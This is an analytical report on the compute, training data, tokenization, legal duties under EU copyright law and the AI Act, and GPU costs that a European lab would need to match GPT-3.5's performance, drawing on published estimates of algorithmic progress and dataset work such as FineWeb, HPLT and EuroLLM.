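The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. The paper uses more than 200 results on two old tests of how well a model predicts text, from models published between 2012 and 2023. It fits a formula that relates prediction error to model size, amount of text and year of publication,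 and the year term captures whatever size and text don't explain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its range of a two- to sixfold fall per year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month figure with two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold a year, and other researchers derived a threefold rate from prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based rate measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

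A simpler method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through them. The slope shows how fast the required compute falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute figures and an index of ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The median rate across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with a tenth of the compute.

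Scher measured how fast others catch up with a capability level once someone has reached it. This should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is attainable and can train on a stronger model's outputs. A European lab aiming at GPT-3.5 would be such a follower, so Scher's question applies here. But the estimated rates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter argued that a method with results like that is unreliable. The commenter also objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that many are reasoning models, which use less training compute but cost more to run. Scher accepted the first point as an important limitation. Scher's overall estimate was lower than the headline figure, at 20-fold a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

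The result is least reliable at GPT-3.5's level. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, between Scher's thresholds of 5 and 10. Scher's main analysis gives rates of 16-fold and 70-fold a year at those thresholds. But both lines begin with GPT-4, which scores 21.5, because the data contain no earlier, weaker model with both a score and a compute estimate. GPT-4 used far more compute than a score of 10 requires, so both lines start much too high. With only the most reliable compute estimates, which exclude GPT-4, the rates fall to 3.2-fold and 1.2-fold. The 1.2-fold rate is also unreliable because it comes from only two models.

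### Revisions and objections

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, reviews the literature. Its figures include sixfold a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with an interval of 2 to 50, and threefold from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The essay's author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, admits that one of those papers assumed all labs had equally good methods and data at any given date. Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The author's own guess, which might change from day to day, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

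*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the minimum compute needed for a given benchmark score has fallen rapidly, but that efficiency also varies widely by developer and by model. On mathematics, models at the 90th percentile were 186 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. This variation matters more to a new lab than the average rate of improvement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the best score attainable for a given pre-training budget. A lab that plans with these estimates assumes it will be about as good as the best labs.

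A deeper objection is that the historical rate came mostly from two changes and depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model at several scales, with and without individual improvements. Their report, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attributes 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels) to the switch from the LSTM, an older network type, to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Most of the rest came from adopting Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens. The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that, of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, was independent of scale.

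This hurts a lab aiming for a fixed level of performance in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 was already a Transformer and, if the guess about its size is right, already had nearly the optimal balance, so the lab can't count those gains again. Second, a lab aiming for an old level of performance is shrinking its compute budget, so it gives up part of any gain that depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that the usual model multiplies algorithmic quality by compute, whereas in practice many improvements help only with enough compute to exploit them.

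The evidence also has a serious gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more compute. They also took the effect of better data from other people's work, and better data may account for most of the recent progress. As Epoch AI points out in its essay, efficiency gains of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a 2019 predecessor of GPT-3. The two designs don't differ by nearly that much, but the training text does, because developers now filter it heavily and write some of it with other models. If better data is the main source of progress since 2022, a lab will have to get or make that data to achieve the savings, because reading papers about model design won't be enough.

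### Extrapolating to 2023 and 2026

The table below starts from Epoch AI's figure of 2.578 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2022, when the first GPT-3.5 model appeared, and applies four constant rates.

| Assumed fall in required compute | December 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (1.8-fold a year) | 9.1 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 8 months (2.8-fold a year) | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²² |
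| Halving every 5 months (5.3-fold a year) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Tenfold a year | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead would double the figures in the eight-month row. Every number is also at least as uncertain as the estimate of GPT-3.5's training compute.

The eight-month halving time fits the 2023 models well. It gives 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP for July 2023, when Llama 2 70B came within a tenth of a point of GPT-3.5 on MMLU using 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate for December would be enough compute to train Mixtral on 5.4 trillion tokens, which is plausible.

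By 2026 the rates give such different estimates that we need actual models to choose between them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3. Epoch AI's essay shows it scoring far above GPT-3 on MMLU, and infers progress of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison. The model scores comfortably above 70%, so 3 × 10²³ FLOP is more than enough for a GPT-3.5-level model.

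EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, suggests that much less compute might be enough. Scher's data lists it among the models with at least 25 points on the Artificial Analysis index, above both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 1.2 billion parameters, it takes 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train per trillion tokens, so even 15 trillion tokens would take only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The eight-month rate gives a similar figure for July 2025, 8 × 10²² FLOP.

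That result deserves less weight, though. The commenter who questioned Scher's method called the model a key data point for the method's trend line and could not explain its performance. The index favours recent kinds of task, on which GPT-3.5 scores close to zero but a small model that reasons at length can do well. MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters has little room to store facts. Compute figures for small models may also be too low, because they leave out the compute used for any larger model whose outputs the developer trained on.

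The faster estimates of how quickly the required compute falls look wrong for GPT-3.5-level performance. If it fell tenfold a year, a lab could now match GPT-3.5 with a compute-optimal model of about 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, the equivalent of 100,000 novels. Nothing in the evidence comes close to that. A tenfold annual reduction may be right for a level that someone reached last year, when most of the obvious efficiency gains are still to come, but it can't continue for nearly five years at the same level.

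### The price of running a model

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This much-quoted figure measures the cost of using a model, not of training one. It is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

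This is the price of answering questions with a finished model, so dividing GPT-3.5's training compute by 13 for every year since 2022 would be wrong. Overtraining shows this most clearly, because it raises training compute and lowers the price of each answer. The 49-billion-parameter model in the example above takes three times as much compute to train and a third as much to run. Prices also fall when chips improve, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. They fall too when competition forces a company to cut its margin, or when investors cover its losses.

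Removing some of these effects lowers the rate considerably. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of running models at a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports its estimate for open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, as 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. That is close to the eight-month halving, but it measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

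Prices also fall more slowly as a level ages. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. GPT-3.5's level is more than four years old. Training compute plausibly follows a similar course, though nobody has shown this. If it does, the compute needed to reach GPT-3.5's level is now falling slowly.

### A budget for 2023 and one for 2026

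For a lab that started in 2023, a sensible range for the final run is 3 × 10²³ to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The low end is based on Mixtral trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and assumes a team as good as Mistral AI's. The high end is the central estimate for GPT-3.5. The best single figure is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, based on Llama 2 70B, though a lab that wanted to pass every test in the strict wording should have planned for somewhat more.

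A lab that starts in late 2026 would need 5 × 10²² to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 10²³ is a reasonable target. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that a run of that size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. A team with excellent data and experience training large models could aim for the lower end of the range. A team that is new to this, or that refuses to train on other models' outputs, should plan for the upper end.

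## Finding enough text

At the late-2026 target of 10²³ FLOP, a compute-optimal model would have 29 billion parameters and need only 0.6 trillion tokens. Labs that overtrain smaller models need more text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would use 2.1 trillion tokens, and a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would use 15 trillion.

*EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves et al., 2025) reports using about 4 trillion tokens for a model that covers all 24 official EU languages, and *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports 15 trillion for a Swiss model. Companies outside Europe often use more. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) puts recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion. A lab aiming at GPT-3.5's level should plan for 2 to 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 to 11 trillion words. The web is the only practical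 source of that much text.

### From web pages to training text

A new lab doesn't have to crawl the web itself, because Common Crawl, a public archive, has collected snapshots of it since 2007. Most open datasets start from these snapshots. The best-documented example is FineWeb, an English dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team made it from 96 snapshots.

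The first step is to separate the article in each saved web page from the menus, adverts and code. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but it keeps too much of this clutter, so Penedo and colleagues extracted the text again from the original pages. This took more computing time, but models trained on the result scored better.

The team then ran a small language classifier on each page and kept those with an English score of at least 0.65, about 40% of all pages. They also dropped adult sites and highly repetitive pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

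Next came the removal of duplicates, since the web is full of mirrors and reposted articles. Nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair, so the team used MinHash, which gives each page a short fingerprint. The program cuts a page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. If s is the share of their five-word runs that two pages have in common, each number has a probability s of being the same for both. The program treats the pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

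1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that are 50% alike have a 5% chance of matching. The chance rises to 77% for pages that are 75% alike, and a match is almost certain for pages that are 90% alike.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were barely better than models trained on the text with duplicates. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that was kept was worse than the 90% that was deleted. The kept text had more adverts and lists of keywords, probably because people copy good pages more often than junk. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models.

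Finally, the team filtered the pages for quality with simple rules. One rule deletes a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another deletes a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The team rejected a popular older rule that deletes every line without final punctuation, because it would have removed about 30% of the text.

| FineWeb after | Tokens left |
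|---|---|
| Text extraction, selection of English and basic filters | 36 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Quality rules | 15 trillion |
| Selection of educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

FineWeb-Edu, in the last row, is a separate and much stricter selection. The team had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 350 billion tokens, this filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%. This matters for a lab that is short of compute, because using the better text requires no extra training compute.

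Penedo and colleagues tested each choice by training small models that differed only in their data. Training over 70 of these models took an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100. A full training run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, so a lab that repeated this research could use more GPU time choosing its text than training its model. Labs can now download the resulting dataset, but it was not available in mid-2023, when the open alternatives were much smaller. SlimPajama, released that June, has 627 billion tokens.

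A model trained only on web text learns too little programming and mathematics, so labs add separate collections of code and mathematical text. The training data for Apertus included 235 billion tokens of permissively licensed code from GitHub and several sets of mathematical web pages, the largest with 260 billion tokens.

### The open collections

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) presents a sister dataset to FineWeb for other languages. The main European alternative comes from HPLT, a publicly funded academic consortium. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection drawn from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the report on EuroLLM's largest model, announced the release of its multilingual web text as EuroWeb.

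| Collection | Size in tokens | Languages | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | English | ODC-By, an open database licence |
| FineWeb2 | about 5 trillion | over 1,000, without English | ODC-By |
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion | nearly 200, just over half English | Metadata in the public domain, no rights granted over the text |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine | Public domain or open licences |
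| EuroLLM's training text | about 4 trillion | 35 | From public datasets, web part released as EuroWeb |
| Apertus's training text | 15 trillion | 1,811 | From public datasets, without sites that opted out |

A lab can't simply add these sizes together, because FineWeb, FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 all use Common Crawl, and Apertus took most of its text from the FineWeb family.

Size is also a poor guide to quality. Oepen and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of four collections and tested them in seven languages. The best data came from MADLAD-400, an older Google collection with a fifth as much non-English text as HPLT 3.0. HPLT 3.0 came second, ahead of FineWeb and the previous HPLT release. Oepen and colleagues have no explanation for MADLAD-400's lead.

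An open licence such as ODC-By covers a web dataset as a collection, but the copyright in each page stays with whoever wrote it. HPLT makes the user responsible for complying with the law.

Common Corpus avoids the problem by including only works whose copyright has expired or whose owners allow reuse, such as old books and newspapers, government documents, open-access papers and code. A compute-optimal model at 10²³ FLOP needs less than a third of it, although Langlais and colleagues consider it large enough only for small models, which is true by current training habits. The bigger doubt is whether a model can learn enough from this kind of text. A 1.2-billion-parameter model that Langlais and colleagues trained on it scored 52.6% on XStoryCloze, a test of picking the right ending for a story. Guessing would score 50%, and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 59.4%. These scores are not enough to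 predict how a larger model would do on MMLU.

More encouragingly, OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that MixtureVitae, a dataset of permissively usable text, matches or beats FineWeb-Edu and is particularly strong in mathematics and code. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, companies and computing centres, helped build the dataset.

### How little text the smaller languages have

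FineWeb has enough text for a lab that only wants to pass the English tests, but a lab that wants to serve Europeans in their own languages soon runs short. The table lists the HPLT 3.0 token counts from Oepen and colleagues and adds the largest model a lab could train on each language alone at 20 tokens per parameter. Catalan, Basque and Galician are regional languages of Spain, and the others are official EU languages.

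| Language | Tokens | Tokens of English for each one | Largest compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 1 | 800 billion parameters |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 24 | 33 billion |
| French | 584 billion | 27 | 29 billion |
| Czech | 126 billion | 127 | 6.3 billion |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 219 | 3.7 billion |
| Catalan | 22 billion | 730 | 1.1 billion |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 5,000 | 160 million |
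| Galician | 3.1 billion | 5,200 | 155 million |

The shortage is less severe than it looks from the last column, because a multilingual model can use what it learned in English when it answers in Finnish. But it still has to learn the Finnish language from Finnish text.

The counts also overstate how much good text there is. Speakers of 23 languages checked samples of HPLT 3.0 and found that most of the pages labelled Bosnian were in Serbian. Quality is also hard to define. One Czech checker marked 34% of the pages as unnatural, while another marked only 1%. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to how little text most languages have online, and to language classifiers trained on the same narrow sources.

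Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can increase the compute needed for languages other than English. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, English words stay whole and Finnish words break into fragments. Developers measure this as fertility, the average number of tokens per word. If English needs 1.25 tokens per word and Finnish 2.5, the model does twice as much arithmetic per Finnish word, and its context window holds half as many words. The 73 billion Finnish tokens would also contain half as many words as 73 billion English ones.

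A larger vocabulary splits words into fewer tokens, but it takes up parameters. EuroLLM-9B's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, and each needs 4,096 parameters at the model's input and another 4,096 at its output. That comes to 1.05 billion of the model's 9.15 billion parameters, and doubling the vocabulary would double that number. Martins and colleagues found that EuroLLM's tokenizer produced about as many tokens per word as tokenizers with twice the vocabulary. Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of almost the same size as EuroLLM's, but it produces fewer tokens per word in English and more in most of the other languages.

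The Apertus team reused the tokenizer from Mistral-Nemo, a Mistral AI model, after comparing four tokenizers on 55 languages. The comparison used the Gini coefficient, normally a measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly the number of tokens needed for the same text varied across languages.

### How EuroLLM mixed its languages

Martins and colleagues built EuroLLM-9B's training text almost entirely from existing collections. The English web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, with a looser educational-score threshold of 2. German, Spanish, French and Italian came from RedPajama-Data-v2, an open web dataset, and the other languages came from four multilingual collections, including HPLT and MADLAD-400. The team also added Wikipedia, code, mathematics and translated sentence pairs, many of them from European institutions.

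To find good pages in languages other than English, the team made a classifier called EuroFilter. They translated English pages that already had FineWeb-Edu scores and trained a small multilingual model to predict the scores from the translations. This extends an English filter to many languages with little effort. It also keeps the filter's criteria, which come from Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page is at school level, so a Portuguese page on local history may well score lower than it deserves.

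The team then divided training into three phases and saved the best text for the end.

| Phase | Tokens | English | Code and mathematics | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 400 billion | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 40 billion | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

Over the whole run, 48% of the training tokens (1.94 trillion) are English, even though the model was made for Europe. Another 1.88 trillion are in the 34 other languages, and 0.22 trillion are code and mathematics.

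The team chose the second-phase mix by testing three candidates on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 80 billion tokens each. One kept English at 48%, one put 15% into code and mathematics, and one cut English to 32.5% to include more of the other languages. Averaged over 11 EU languages, the third did best on MMLU and HellaSwag but slightly worse on a set of school science questions. For the last phase, the team ran similar tests on the 9-billion-parameter model itself.

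EuroLLM-9B improved markedly in the second phase. In the third, its MMLU score rose even faster, but its HellaSwag score fell a little. Martins and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra code and mathematics. We can't attribute all the gains to the better text, because the team also lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, in both phases, and this usually improves scores by itself.

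The second and third phases also include the training problems from GSM8K, one of the tests in the strict definition of success. This is legitimate because the test problems are separate, but a model trained on thousands of similar problems should score higher than its general ability would suggest. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4, according to its report on that model. For a fair comparison with GPT-3.5, we would need to know whether it was trained on these problems too.

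For EuroLLM-22B, the team scored all the multilingual web pages with EuroFilter and sorted them into three tiers, one for each training phase. The 9B model's first phase had used multilingual web pages without these scores. *EuroLLM-22B* also describes adding 60 billion tokens of books and code in the 22B model's last phase to teach it to handle longer documents.

### Repeating text

A lab that runs out of Finnish can show the model the same Finnish again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how far this goes, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. After that the benefit faded. They fitted the formula

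effective tokens = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text, 16 are worth 10.6, and 40 are worth 15.2. However long the lab continues, the total never exceeds 16.4.

Four passes over the 73 billion Finnish tokens in HPLT 3.0 are worth about as much as 270 billion tokens of new text, which is plenty for one language in a mixed model. The Basque text is worth at most 52 billion, however often the lab repeats it.

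Repeating some pages more than others can improve a model. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots but recorded how many copies each page had. Pages with a moderate number of copies passed the quality filters most often, so the team repeated them up to ten times. This gave good text more weight than a single copy would, and the models improved.

Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word, which is a legal risk if someone else owns them. The Apertus team reduced memorisation with Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the training signal. The model never learns to predict the omitted tokens in a passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original when it starts to reproduce that passage. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training text up to 128 times. Hernández-Cano and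 colleagues report that the model did not reproduce them verbatim.

### What synthetic text adds

The other way to get more text in a small language is to generate it by machine. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes the largest European attempt, which translated 100 billion tokens of good English web text into 36 languages. This produced 4.8 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion per language, slightly more than all the Czech text in HPLT 3.0.

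The developers tested training on translated English text in five languages with more plentiful text. Models trained on the translations needed about 72% fewer tokens to match those trained on native text from HPLT 2.0. With 100 billion tokens each, the translation-trained models scored about 15% higher. Part of this advantage probably comes from the quality of the source text, since the translations were of carefully selected English pages and the native pages were more ordinary. Native text was still better for Norwegian idioms and questions about Norwegian culture. The developers also found that multiple-choice tests miss differences in translation quality, so a model can score well and still write awkward Norwegian.

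Translation adds no new facts, because all 36 versions come from the same English pages. It mainly helps the model express in Finnish or Czech what it could already learn in English. For a lab that needs 15 trillion tokens, these 4.8 trillion are therefore worth less than the same amount of new text.

Other projects have models write text from scratch or rewrite it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) mentions an extreme case, SYNTH, which has over 41 billion words derived from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 700,000 words per article. EuroLLM-9B's last training phase includes about 1.7 million synthetic samples, most of them for mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote questions and answered them, another Qwen model graded the answers, and the team kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. This is a form of distillation, so some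 of EuroLLM's mathematical ability comes from compute that Alibaba paid for.

### What the law allows

Training a model requires copying text, which usually needs permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't reserved the right. Owners of material on the web must reserve it in a machine-readable way. Universities and other research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of it. A public lab can therefore use some text that a start-up can't, although the research exception is a weak basis for a commercial product.

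Most websites that opt out use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Common Crawl obeys the file on the day it visits, so its archive still holds older articles from a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024. The Apertus team applied the opt-outs retroactively. It fetched the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English domains and the million non-English domains with the most text, then deleted every page those files blocked, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. If a site had no file available, the team kept its text.

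The EU's AI Act adds two duties for companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they train it. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs, and they must publish a summary of the training content using the European Commission's template. Companies that release open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties.

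Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and would not change these two duties or their dates.

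Whether the duties apply depends partly on training compute. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-3.5, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, lies between the two thresholds. A lab that starts in late 2026 would be close to the lower one. At 5 × 10²² FLOP it would probably escape both duties, and at 3 × 10²³ FLOP it would have to meet them but would still be 33 times below the upper threshold.

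### Whether the rules are a handicap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how excluding websites that opt out affects a model's test scores. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and another on the same dataset without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The first model averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the second averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

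The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from one test, WinoGrande, where it scored five points higher. Without that test, it would be 0.3 points behind. One reason the difference is so small is that other sites republish blocked articles. Even after filtering, 0.27% of the documents shared a run of 50 tokens or words with text from the New York Times site, compared with 0.35% before.

The filtering made the model worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to fool it. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on permitted text and gave it a final stretch of training with or without the blocked sites. Adding the blocked medical sites noticeably improved its factual knowledge, so a lab that wants a medical assistant may need to buy licences for such sites.

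Each training run from scratch in these experiments used only about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of what a GPT-3.5-level model needs. Both main models scored 32% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the results give little evidence about whether the blocked sites matter for a model that has to reach 70%. Larger models also remember more rare facts, and specialist publishers may be an important source of those.

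Apertus is better evidence on quantity, because its developers removed the opted-out sites and still had enough text for 15 trillion tokens of training, the top of the range that a GPT-3.5-level model needs. Taking 8% from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would leave 13.8 trillion. On these figures, opt-outs don't stop a European lab from reaching GPT-3.5's level. Fan and colleagues found that websites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers only in mid-2023, so a lab that gathered its text in early 2023 would have lost even less.

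One argument that the rules are a handicap is that they add legal risk. A published summary of the training data helps copyright owners work out whom to sue, and a small company can't afford many lawsuits. Langlais and colleagues cite GEITje, a Dutch model that its developer took down after complaints about its training data. American developers rely on "fair use", an exception in US copyright law, and courts are still deciding how it applies to AI. If the developers win, they can train on books and articles that a European start-up has to leave out or pay for. However, an American company that offers its model in the EU has the same duty to publish a summary and a copyright policy, so the AI Act gives it little advantage.

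The opt-outs could also grow. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that robots.txt files fully blocked about 5% of C4, a widely used web dataset, while websites' terms of service restricted 45%. Lawyers disagree about whether terms written in ordinary language count as a machine-readable opt-out. If they do, and FineWeb lost the same share, about 8 trillion tokens would remain, enough for a GPT-3.5-level model in English. Smaller languages have much less text to spare, so a lab would have to repeat or translate more text to make up for the loss.

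## Finding the chips in Europe

Once its text is ready, a lab needs chips it can keep running for weeks. The compute budget determines how many chips it needs and for how long.

### From FLOP to days and dollars

Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format that labs usually train in. Mistral AI planned to rent 1,536 of them that year. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size delivers

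1,536 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 6.08 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The central estimate for GPT-3.5's training compute is 2.578 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the cluster's speed, a run of that size would take 4.24 million seconds, or 49 days, and use 1.81 million GPU-hours.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes a cloud price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and describes $2 as the general trend. At $2, the run costs $3.6 million, and each extra dollar per hour adds $1.8 million.

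Prices in 2023 were probably higher. Rahman, Owen and You estimated in late 2023 that 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which implies roughly $3 or more per GPU-hour. For 2026, the grant-listing website Granted values free time on European supercomputers at the equivalent of about $3 per GPU-hour. This is a rough valuation rather than an actual price, but it is a reason not to assume that older chips have become cheap. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs $5.4 million.

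The table repeats the calculation for the smaller budgets and for 30% utilisation. The days are for a cluster of 1,536 H100s, and the costs are for $2 to $3 an hour.

| Final run (FLOP) | GPU-hours at 40% | Days | Cost | GPU-hours at 30% | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (GPT-3.5 estimate) | 1.81 million | 49 | $3.6–5.4 million | 2.41 million | 65 | $4.8–7.2 million |
| 8 × 10²³ (best figure for 2023) | 562,000 | 15 | $1.1–1.7 million | 749,000 | 20 | $1.5–2.2 million |
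| 3 × 10²³ | 211,000 | 5.7 | $420,000–630,000 | 281,000 | 7.6 | $560,000–840,000 |
| 10²³ (target for late 2026) | 70,000 | 1.9 | $140,000–210,000 | 94,000 | 2.5 | $190,000–280,000 |
| 5 × 10²² | 35,000 | 1.0 | $70,000–110,000 | 47,000 | 1.3 | $90,000–140,000 |

A lab that starts in late 2026 could finish the 10²³ FLOP run in 46 days on 64 H100s, which fit in eight ordinary servers. This is more realistic than renting 1,536 chips for two days.

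### What the final run leaves out

Experiments and failed runs also use compute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that a whole project takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run (90% range), with a median of about 2.2. They based this range on GPT-3, two open models of similar size (BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B) and Meta's computing infrastructure. At these multiples, a project with a final run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP needs 0.7 to 2.2 million GPU-hours, which cost $1.3 million to $4.5 million at $2 an hour.

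The multiple can be larger when the final run is small, because data experiments on the scale of FineWeb's would cost more than the run itself. It can also be larger at the frontier. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The final run of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, accounts for at most a quarter of that. At the high end of each of Epoch AI's estimates, 100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour would cost $1.2 billion. But OpenAI was developing several models at once and looking for methods that nobody had published. A lab aiming for a 2022 level can copy most of its methods from papers, so it should need far fewer experiments.

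Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the total cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, if their company shares are included, and 19–33% if not. With shares included, computing hardware made up 47–64% and energy only 2–6%.

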